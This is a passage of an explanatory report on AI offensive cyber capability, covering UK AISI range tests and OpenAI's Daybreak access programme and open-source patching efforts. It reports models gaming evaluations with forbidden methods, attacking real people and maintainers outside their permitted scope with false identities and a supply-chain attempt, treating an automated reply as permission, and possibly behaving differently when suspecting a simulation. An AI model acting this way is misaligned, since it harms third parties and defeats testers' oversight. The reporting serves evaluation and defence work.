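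Results also depend on how much computing AISI allows. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on the first two ranges, finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used and does not level off. Roughly,

steps completed ≈ a + b × log(tokens)

where a and b depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. AISI stopped at 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. A well-funded attacker could afford far more, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

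Cheating can inflate a model's score. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder relays an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether one method would break the rules, then chose another forbidden method. Testers who check only whether the model produced the flag would count such a run as a success, so they also have to read the transcripts.

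### Measuring progress in hours of human work

There are too few ranges to show a trend, so AISI also estimates a cyber time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks are narrow, such as working out what a program does without its source code or exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates each model's time horizon from how its success rate varies with task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

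In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows over a year by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ d)

which is 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate, and to about 94 minutes at the faster one.

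Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or a single jump. The test can't settle this because it has become too easy. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. If a model's success rate stays above 80% on every task, the test can show only that its horizon is longer than the longest task.

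AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which made the tasks harder. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps older and newer models comparable, but the results understate what the newer ones can do.

The estimate for the period before Mythos Preview looks fairly solid. When AISI left out any single model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked separately with ten security professionals and got 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used 50% reliability instead of 80%, so its time horizons aren't comparable with AISI's, but both groups found progress speeding up. Neither measured how quickly models are improving against defended networks.

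### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. Its machines have automatic protection. The model starts without a password and has to obtain a reusable administrator credential for the research systems. AISI told the model only this goal and did not plant a route to it.

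Both Astra models generated hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These costs would hardly deter a criminal group, whose main obstacle is obtaining such a model without its safeguards.

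Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still manage that about one time in twenty. The larger doubts concern the network:

- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines facing the outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's own description of this as starting from "assumed compromise".
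- AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- No person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to alarms.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

The first two made the test easier. The effect of the last is harder to judge, because a small, tidy network lacks the forgotten machines and old passwords that help real intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

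Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. But he said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. His assessment seems about right, given how many organisations take weeks to patch and have nobody watching the network at night.

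According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public product has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. This reply is consistent with AISI's findings, because AISI tested the model without those safeguards.

### Attacks outside the task

AISI also had an incident in its own testing from 25 to 28 July 2026, when it ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges with live internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. In 19 instances, the models acted against real people and organisations, including by creating false identities and trying to deceive software maintainers. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these instances and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, and the researchers traced all of them to "a few connected behaviors", according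 to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that the intended target uses. According to the technical report Willison quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

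As in the companies' summer incidents, the tester's choices were part of the cause. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI intended everything outside the simulated range to be off limits, but the models could reach the open internet and their classifiers were off. The danger was already known, since AISI started these runs four days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. AISI has since changed the security of its test systems.

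In AISI's next test of this behaviour, language models simulated the network, the websites and the people, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive developers, argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

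Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in fewer runs, never did. Another reported figure, 60 of 499 challenges, is 12%, so it must measure something else or cover different runs. The 29.2% figure is better for comparing models because AISI measured the older ones the same way.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the attacks fell substantially when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that anything not listed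 was out of scope, but Astra still completed some. Clear instructions therefore help, as Anthropic had argued about its own incidents, but they do not prevent every attack.

A simulation makes it harder to interpret what the model intended. Astra may have noticed signs that the environment wasn't real and attacked more freely, or behaved better than it otherwise would. AISI calls this the main limitation of the test. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, it still thinks the model could attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

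### How the results fit the developers' ratings

AISI's results mostly support OpenAI's capability ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical and both Astra models at Critical. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded, while both Astra models succeeded in every attempt that was completed.

What the Astra models did in Zero Energy is close to one of OpenAI's two conditions for a Critical rating, novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* says their behaviour supports that rating. The other condition, working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems, can't be tested in a simulated company network. AISI's supporting results also came three months after OpenAI had rated and released GPT-6 Astra. AISI's December results don't cover the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI also rates Critical, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2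 Astra and Sol*.

In OpenAI's decoy tests, Astra never attacked and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in more than half of cases, but in AISI's simulations Astra attacked more often than Sol. Both results can be true because the scenarios differed. OpenAI placed its decoys beside nearly impossible exploit-writing puzzles, while AISI built its scenarios around the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted in July. Astra may have learned to avoid attacking in the first kind of scenario but not the second. Publishing only the decoy result would have given readers too favourable a picture of Astra, which is a good argument for having an outside tester choose some of the scenarios.

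Mythos Preview has no cyber rating to compare, because Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which supports Anthropic's claim that it was unusually capable.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, does similar work, but OpenAI and Anthropic made public its findings on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5 and could choose what to report. CAISI has also published jointly with AISI. In late 2024, when both had other names, they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

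In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. They published the assessment while Moonshot was still preparing to release the model's weights.

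## OpenAI's Daybreak programme and its $1 billion in credits

In December 2025, OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme for defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The programme opened as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. By May, OpenAI had launched Daybreak, a larger effort that now includes trusted access, security software, training and partnerships.

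The pilot loosened restrictions on a model that OpenAI sold to everyone. OpenAI then developed two models specifically for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as a shift beyond GPT-5.4's design, which kept a person closely involved. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor there, thought GPT-5.5-Cyber was more useful for work with many steps, such as finding a bug, proposing a patch, testing it and trying again if the test failed. He considered this improvement more important than higher benchmark scores.

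OpenAI's *Daybreak* (22 June 2026) says that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly meant to refuse fewer requests. The full version was also better at hacking, scoring 39.5% on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, compared with 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

### Blue and Red

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders still faced high refusal rates at all the leading AI companies in August. On 10 August, OpenAI divided trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

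According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Blue tier removed the automatic checks around GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model's trained refusals. The Red tier gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI compared how often its models completed a set of high-risk requests, such as getting around a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the requested Mac program, which reads Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompt.

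On this test, Blue makes almost no difference. But the test covers work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it shows little about how much Blue helps with code review or malware analysis. OpenAI gives no completion rate for those tasks.

The specialised model refuses less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but does not always perform better. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit on attempts and scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which states that the specialised model beat OpenAI's other models at every task.

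By late November, the tiers worked as follows.

| Access | Who can apply | Models with fewer refusals | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | Secure code review, patching, planning for likely attacks |
| Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Sorting vulnerability reports, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
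| Red | Businesses and other organisations | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra and its newer relatives, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |
| Red with separate approval | Red organisations that OpenAI selects | GPT-6 Cyber as well | The same, with the most capable model |

Daybreak also includes products whose names are easily confused with those of its access tiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* describes Red Team, which tests web applications, and Defense Factory, which prepares patches for engineers to review.

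OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest specialised model on 5 November. The model is rated Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI offers it only to selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra refused them all when OpenAI ran it with Blue access. The industrial security company Dragos used GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant to find two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the settings of protective relays, which trip circuit breakers.

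OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a tester sets. Without standing instructions, it avoided attacking services outside the permitted scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The failure rate fell from about one in 18 tests to one in 1,400, and with standing instructions OpenAI saw no failures. Staying in scope is especially important for a model that rarely refuses, because customers use it on networks where a wrong target may belong to someone else.

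Blue fell behind as Red gained stronger models. In August, Blue offered OpenAI's best general-purpose model with looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* shows that Blue's default model was still GPT-5.6 Sol when Astra went on sale in September. Blue customers can use Astra, but only with the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working on looser safeguards for them.

### How OpenAI checks applicants

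Individuals who want Blue must have a paid account, turn on Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key before they can start the identity check. Advanced Account Security disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. The key is a small device that users must have with them when they sign in. OpenAI said it would require the key from 1 September and gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

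Passing these checks doesn't guarantee access, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended work and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Applicants must be at least 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification.

OpenAI reviews organisations separately and may ask about their security work and how they plan to use the models. Red requires stronger verification, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses approved in advance. After an organisation is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects. Customers must join a separate partner programme to use Daybreak in products that serve outsiders.

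Most of these measures guard against stolen accounts, and do less to stop a verified customer from attacking a system without permission.

### From an open letter to a billion dollars

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter warning that defences must be ready before AI-driven attacks become common. A week later, OpenAI put the number of signatories at over 150. The letter called for collective action across industry and government but gave no funding amounts, so nobody could later check whether a signatory had done its share.

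On 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations with small security budgets (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It gave priority to water and power companies, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The programme began in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

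None of the $1 billion is a cash grant. OpenAI describes it in one place as covering subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access alone. *Daybreak*, the programme's main page, calls it "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Whether it includes technical support matters to a defender such as a water company, because an hour with an engineer may help it more than another million tokens. Subsidised access can also mean a discount, whereas credits usually mean free use.

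OpenAI is "targeting" use of the full amount within six months, which would be by early March 2027. It does not say what happens to unused credits or what participants will pay afterwards.

The most concrete part is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat intelligence with thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. OpenAI will give a first group of water and public-sector defenders access to Daybreak, guided training, and hands-on help checking findings and organising repairs. If the pilot works, it could become a model for other MS-ISAC members.

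OpenAI does not say how many organisations are in the pilot. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes the pilot as covering more than 40 states, but that figure probably comes from a separate meeting OpenAI hosted that week for utility companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia.

Before the pledge, OpenAI offered states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used the support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm they worked, while water service continued. It names no utility and doesn't say how much of the $1 million the teams used or how many flaws they fixed.

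### What defenders have done with the access

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the $1 billion in credits defenders have used, how many organisations have enrolled or how many flaws they have fixed using the credits. In November, two months into the six-month period, OpenAI was still inviting eligible defenders to "register their interest" on the programme's page. The results on that page are for open-source projects, which OpenAI supports through a separate effort called Patch the Planet.

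When OpenAI announced the pledge, it said thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces already used Daybreak. These include security companies, defence organisations and police forces, so the figure is weak evidence that small utilities use it. The figure also predates the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused it.

OpenAI has published more about governments. It says the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. That is heavy use, but it doesn't show whether NATO's networks are safer. OpenAI also lists the Ukrainian government and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among its users.

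Two of the cases in OpenAI's account include completed repairs:

- The EU agency ENISA found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and all four have published fixes.
- CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, found six flaws in MikroTik RouterOS, the operating system of a widely used brand of router. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed.

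These are OpenAI's own summaries, but they are easier to check than a token count because other organisations published the fixes. The Polish case comes unusually close to showing that attacks were prevented, although OpenAI doesn't make clear whether criminals carried out those attacks or researchers did so in tests. People directed the work and tested the findings on real devices, so the results are not due to the model alone.

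OpenAI also cites a review by ENISA and the EU's own response team that covered 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. The review used several companies' models, so the 95% isn't a success rate for OpenAI's models alone.

The six-month target is ambitious compared with NATO's consumption. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, NATO's heaviest month would be worth $1.5 million. Spending $1 billion on tokens alone in six months would take about 110 customers using that much every month. Split evenly among 2,000 organisations, it would be $500,000 each. Few rural water companies could use that much computing well in half a year, so OpenAI will need many more participants, generous accounting or heavy spending on training to reach its target.

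### What the credits are worth

OpenAI sets the price of its models, so it also decides how much computing $1 billion represents. The Next Web objects that OpenAI has not given a list price to measure the subsidy against, which leaves the figure describing "the size of the gesture". OpenAI's actual cost depends on how much of the price the customer still pays:

cost to OpenAI = list price × (computing cost as a share of the price − share paid by the customer)

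If computing costs OpenAI 40% of the list price, giving away $1 billion of use at list price would cost it $400 million. If customers instead paid half price, OpenAI would receive $500 million for the same use and make $100 million. OpenAI does not publish these cost figures, and the true cost of a free credit may be higher or lower than in this example.

A week after pledging $1 billion in credits, OpenAI announced that every verified government body in the United States would qualify for Blue at half price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says agencies can also request Red at the standard price. OpenAI says the offer builds on the $1 billion pledge, but does not say whether the discounts count towards it.

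The credits are valuable to a utility that couldn't otherwise afford a code review, however little they cost OpenAI. But the cost matters when comparing pledges, because $1 billion in credits costs a developer much less than $1 billion in engineers' salaries.

The Next Web also warns that the subsidy installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. The risk is smaller for one-off fixes, because a flaw that a utility fixes during the six months stays fixed if it later stops using the model. But a utility that relies on the model to monitor its alerts every day would have to pay whatever OpenAI charges later or go back to monitoring them itself. OpenAI's government offer reduces this risk for public bodies, because its prices last until the end of 2028.

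Large customers can protect themselves by comparing competing products. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, said it would do this by studying its token use and the economics of AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. A small bank or water company is unlikely to have anyone to do such an analysis.

### Who will act on the findings?

The Next Web thinks most of the eligible organisations have nobody to read a scanner's output. A rural water authority with a better scanner, it writes, "still has the same two engineers". Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* adds that many need workers who understand the physical systems they are defending. Someone who follows a model's advice without that knowledge could shut down a pump while trying to protect it.

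OpenAI largely accepts the point. It writes in its announcement that access is "only useful" if defenders have the training and support to use it, so the pledge includes both. It also reaches smaller organisations through security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the models on a client's systems, check the findings and help with repairs. The client never gets direct access to the models, so it doesn't need anyone who can supervise them. By September, partners offered more than 35 such products and services.

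Working through a partner is probably the better route for an organisation with two engineers, but OpenAI does not say whether the $1 billion in credits can cover the partner's fees. A partner also cannot fix every flaw it finds, because much of the software in a water plant belongs to suppliers. For instance, the maker of the relay software has to fix the flaws Dragos found in it, however many credits a power company has.

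Evidence from the utilities would help settle the question. OpenAI's announcement quotes none of them, and OpenAI is the only source on the earlier help for water systems.

### Light checks and lost access

For *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz interviewed Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics start-up and looks for software flaws as a hobby. Justicz had Blue access and used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine code in which he had found a bug years earlier. Within two hours, the model found a severe flaw that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, has since fixed the flaw.

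Justicz had joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He complained that OpenAI seemed to have recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. He said he had spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits, volunteer work that OpenAI's credits are supposed to support.

The claim that Blue got worse is one user's impression, and OpenAI's documentation only partly supports it. In late November, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Justicz used, was still on the list of models with fewer refusals. But anyone who switched to a newer model such as Astra would have met the full safeguards again, which could easily make Blue seem worse.

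Other Blue users lost their access. OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It calls this "our error" and apologises. The users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI doesn't say how many people this affected or what had gone wrong. If the faulty process had approved people without checking them properly, light checks also caused legitimate researchers to lose access later.

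OpenAI's security keys make it harder for a thief to use an account, but they would not have changed what Justicz had to prove about himself. An honest researcher and a criminal can both buy a key, and both may have a driving licence. As long as the check is this simple, OpenAI has a good reason to keep its strongest models out of Blue. People like Justicz then can't use those models, because individuals can't apply for Red, even if they have already found serious flaws.

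Security professionals told Fernholz that such limits put them at a disadvantage, since attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Hugging Face ran into such limits when it tried to analyse the July attack on its systems. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue solves this problem. It does so only for organisations that OpenAI has approved before an attack begins, and only on models whose safeguards Blue loosens.

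## Money and engineers for open-source maintainers

Reports of flaws in open-source software end up with its maintainers, whoever finds the flaw and whichever model they use. The curl project used to pay outsiders for each real vulnerability they reported, but stopped after receiving many worthless AI-generated reports. The bad reports then stopped, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). By April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was receiving more reports than before, and a larger share of them described real vulnerabilities than in 2024. He expected this "avalanche" to make the overload worse, since somebody has to fix each real flaw.

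Bounties attract bad reports because AI has made such reports almost free to write. Sending one pays off whenever

chance of a reward × size of the reward > cost of writing the report

If the reward is $500 and an unchecked AI-generated report has a 1% chance of winning it, the sender earns $5 per report on average, while each report may cost a few cents. The project has to read about 100 of these reports to find one real flaw, which takes 200 hours at two hours each.

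The maintainer of Little CMS, a colour management library, tested whether people sending security reports had looked at the code. According to Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer added a comment saying that a passage of code could overflow, although data checks elsewhere in the program made this impossible. Within days, "high importance" reports of the nonexistent flaw arrived, and most of the senders didn't answer when the maintainer wrote back.

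Some projects now ask people who report security flaws to do more of the work. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts widely used infrastructure software, tells them to send a tested demonstration that the flaw is exploitable and warns that reports without one will get low priority. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) adds that a model may refuse to build the demonstration, in which case the person reporting the flaw has to write it. AI developers' safeguards can therefore delay evidence that saves maintainers time.

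Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers' main problem had changed from poor reports to too many good ones. He dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving defenders their stronger models. If he is right, the programmes meant to help defenders also added to maintainers' workload.

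### Grants, free tools and a public contest

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services. Two of its security initiatives, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, manage the money. Alpha-Omega pays for security audits and places experts in important projects. By then it had made just over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, so the new sum is large for this field. But Alpha-Omega hopes to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split evenly among 200,000 projects, $12.5 million is about $60 each, so most could expect shared tools at best.

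In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned, "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He added that OpenSSF could support projects whose overworked maintainers need help sorting and processing AI-generated reports. A grant reduces a backlog only if it pays for someone's working hours, and few people know a given project well enough to judge its flaws.

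Anthropic also gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations when it launched Project Glasswing, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. This is much less than the $100 million it offered in usage credits, but the organisations can spend the $4 million on reviewers' wages.

Google has mostly contributed tools. Its AI system Big Sleep finds flaws, and a newer one, CodeMender, writes fixes. In October 2025, the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a program for processing video, fixed a memory error that Big Sleep had found in code for displaying a 30-year-old computer game. They then asked publicly whether it was fair for "trillion dollar corporations" to search hobbyists' code and expect volunteers to repair it. According to ReversingLabs, their main demand was that Google send patches. CodeMender meets that demand only if maintainers can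 come to trust its patches in less time than they would need to write their own.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, also set a public precedent with the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The contest produced resources that anyone can use, though it did not reduce any particular maintainer's workload. Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, has published open-source versions of its patching agents and used flaws from the final to test newer models. Anyone who runs such agents still has to pay for the model.

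### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 to give open-source projects engineers' time, which grants and tools don't provide. Each selected project gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a week and six months of ChatGPT Pro. The engineer first asks the maintainers what they need and which parts of the code have had little attention. The engineer then uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws, checks the results and writes fixes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before it reached a maintainer, because the models still produce many false alarms. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

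In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers accepted 37. Trail of Bits (2026) published a list with a reference to each change, so outsiders can check these figures. The changes weren't all security fixes, so the number accepted doesn't show how many vulnerabilities were repaired. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* mentions new tests, a clearer confirmation message in Python's package index and new features for a cryptography library, work that can make a project easier to maintain.

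The programme's public dashboard tracks the progress of the findings. Exame (2026) recorded the count on 25 October, and Trail of Bits had updated it by 5 November.

| | 25 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 68 | 72 |
| Findings reported | 1,995 | 2,055 |
| Findings without a patch | 1,316 | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 679 | 679 |
| Patches accepted | 466 | 472 |

Slow or reluctant maintainers explain only a small part of the backlog, because most findings have no patch for them to consider. In November only 33% of the findings had a patch. Maintainers had accepted 70% of those patches and had 207 left to consider, while 1,376 findings had no patch. Over the eleven days between the two counts, the engineers reported 60 more findings, the number of patches written did not change, and maintainers accepted six more patches. That is a short period, and the dashboard may lag behind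 the work.

The terms of the programme probably explain much of the gap between findings and patches. Projects average 29 findings and 9 patches each. An engineer who spends five working days on a project would have to write almost two patches a day while also searching for bugs and checking them, which leaves little room to go faster. This is only a rough guide, because some engineers may have stayed longer. Trail of Bits argues that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that the hard part is confirming a finding, rating it correctly and writing a patch the maintainer will accept.

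Even so, maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of Patch the Planet's findings, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported from its own scans. The engineers could plausibly explain the difference, but Patch the Planet's maintainers had also agreed to take part, and may have had more time or interest than those who simply received a report.

Some projects hardly need the patches. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of a private report from Trail of Bits. A maintainer of another project praised the findings as accurate and added that "it will take us a while to get through them all". Another said the patches needed only minor changes. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they show only that some maintainers were very satisfied.

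The engineers also found an easy way to reduce the load. Without guidance, the models rate almost every flaw as critical. A written description of what the project does and doesn't promise to protect against helps considerably. The one from pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, removed many false alarms. A maintainer has to write this document only once, but it helps only if the people who send reports give it to their models.

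An accepted patch must still reach users. *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took more than three months to patch critical systems. Older versions of a program add to the delay, as they did with Copy Fail, because someone has to adapt the fix to each one. Trail of Bits says it uses OpenAI's Codex to cut this work from days to hours per fix, with people reviewing the result.

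### What the 948 Linux cases are

OpenAI has also searched open-source software itself. In autumn 2026 it had agents examine a mid-October version of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it offers only to selected customers. OpenAI narrowed the results in stages:

2,308 suspected flaws → 1,724 reproduced → 1,169 working exploits → 948 separate cases

In the last stage, OpenAI grouped exploits that the same candidate patch would stop. Three exploits that all depend on one missing check would count as one case. The 948 is an estimate of how many separate repairs the kernel needs, and it depends on the candidate patches being correct. Every case lets someone who already has an ordinary account take full control of the machine, as Copy Fail did, but none provides a way in from outside.

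Press accounts describe the 948 cases differently. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported 948 potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. Both are partly right, since each case has a working exploit and a candidate patch. But "potential" is an understatement, because the agents had demonstrated every case.

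OpenAI's figures don't match CyberScoop's further statement that owners had patched all the flaws. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers reports and candidate patches for 304 critical flaws, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. After ten days and another manual check, 61 fixes were in the main version of the kernel and 43 more were waiting to go in. If all 61 belong to the 304, maintainers had fixed 20% of them. That is quick for ten days, but it leaves most of the 948 open. Clubic, citing Fortune, reports that 588 of the cases were previously unknown.

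This single search of one program cost about $1.21 million at the prices OpenAI charges developers, or nearly $1,300 per case. That is about a tenth of what seven companies jointly gave to open-source security in March. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company was doing such work for free. The $1.21 million does not include the time the kernel's maintainers had to spend checking the reports.

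Linux maintainers may be keeping up with new reports. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, on 8 November. He wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". Linux has far more contributors than most open-source projects, and many of them are paid, so it is a poor guide to how a library with two volunteers would cope.

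GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which also has paid staff. Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity, and the model showed that 30 known problems were worse than Mozilla had thought. OpenAI's researchers sent proposed patches with their reports, and Mozilla soon fixed more than 60 of the findings. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, told Help Net Security (*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026) that several generations of AI models had already examined the browser. Maintainers can therefore expect another batch of flaws whenever a stronger model appears.

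### Can maintainers trust AI-written patches?

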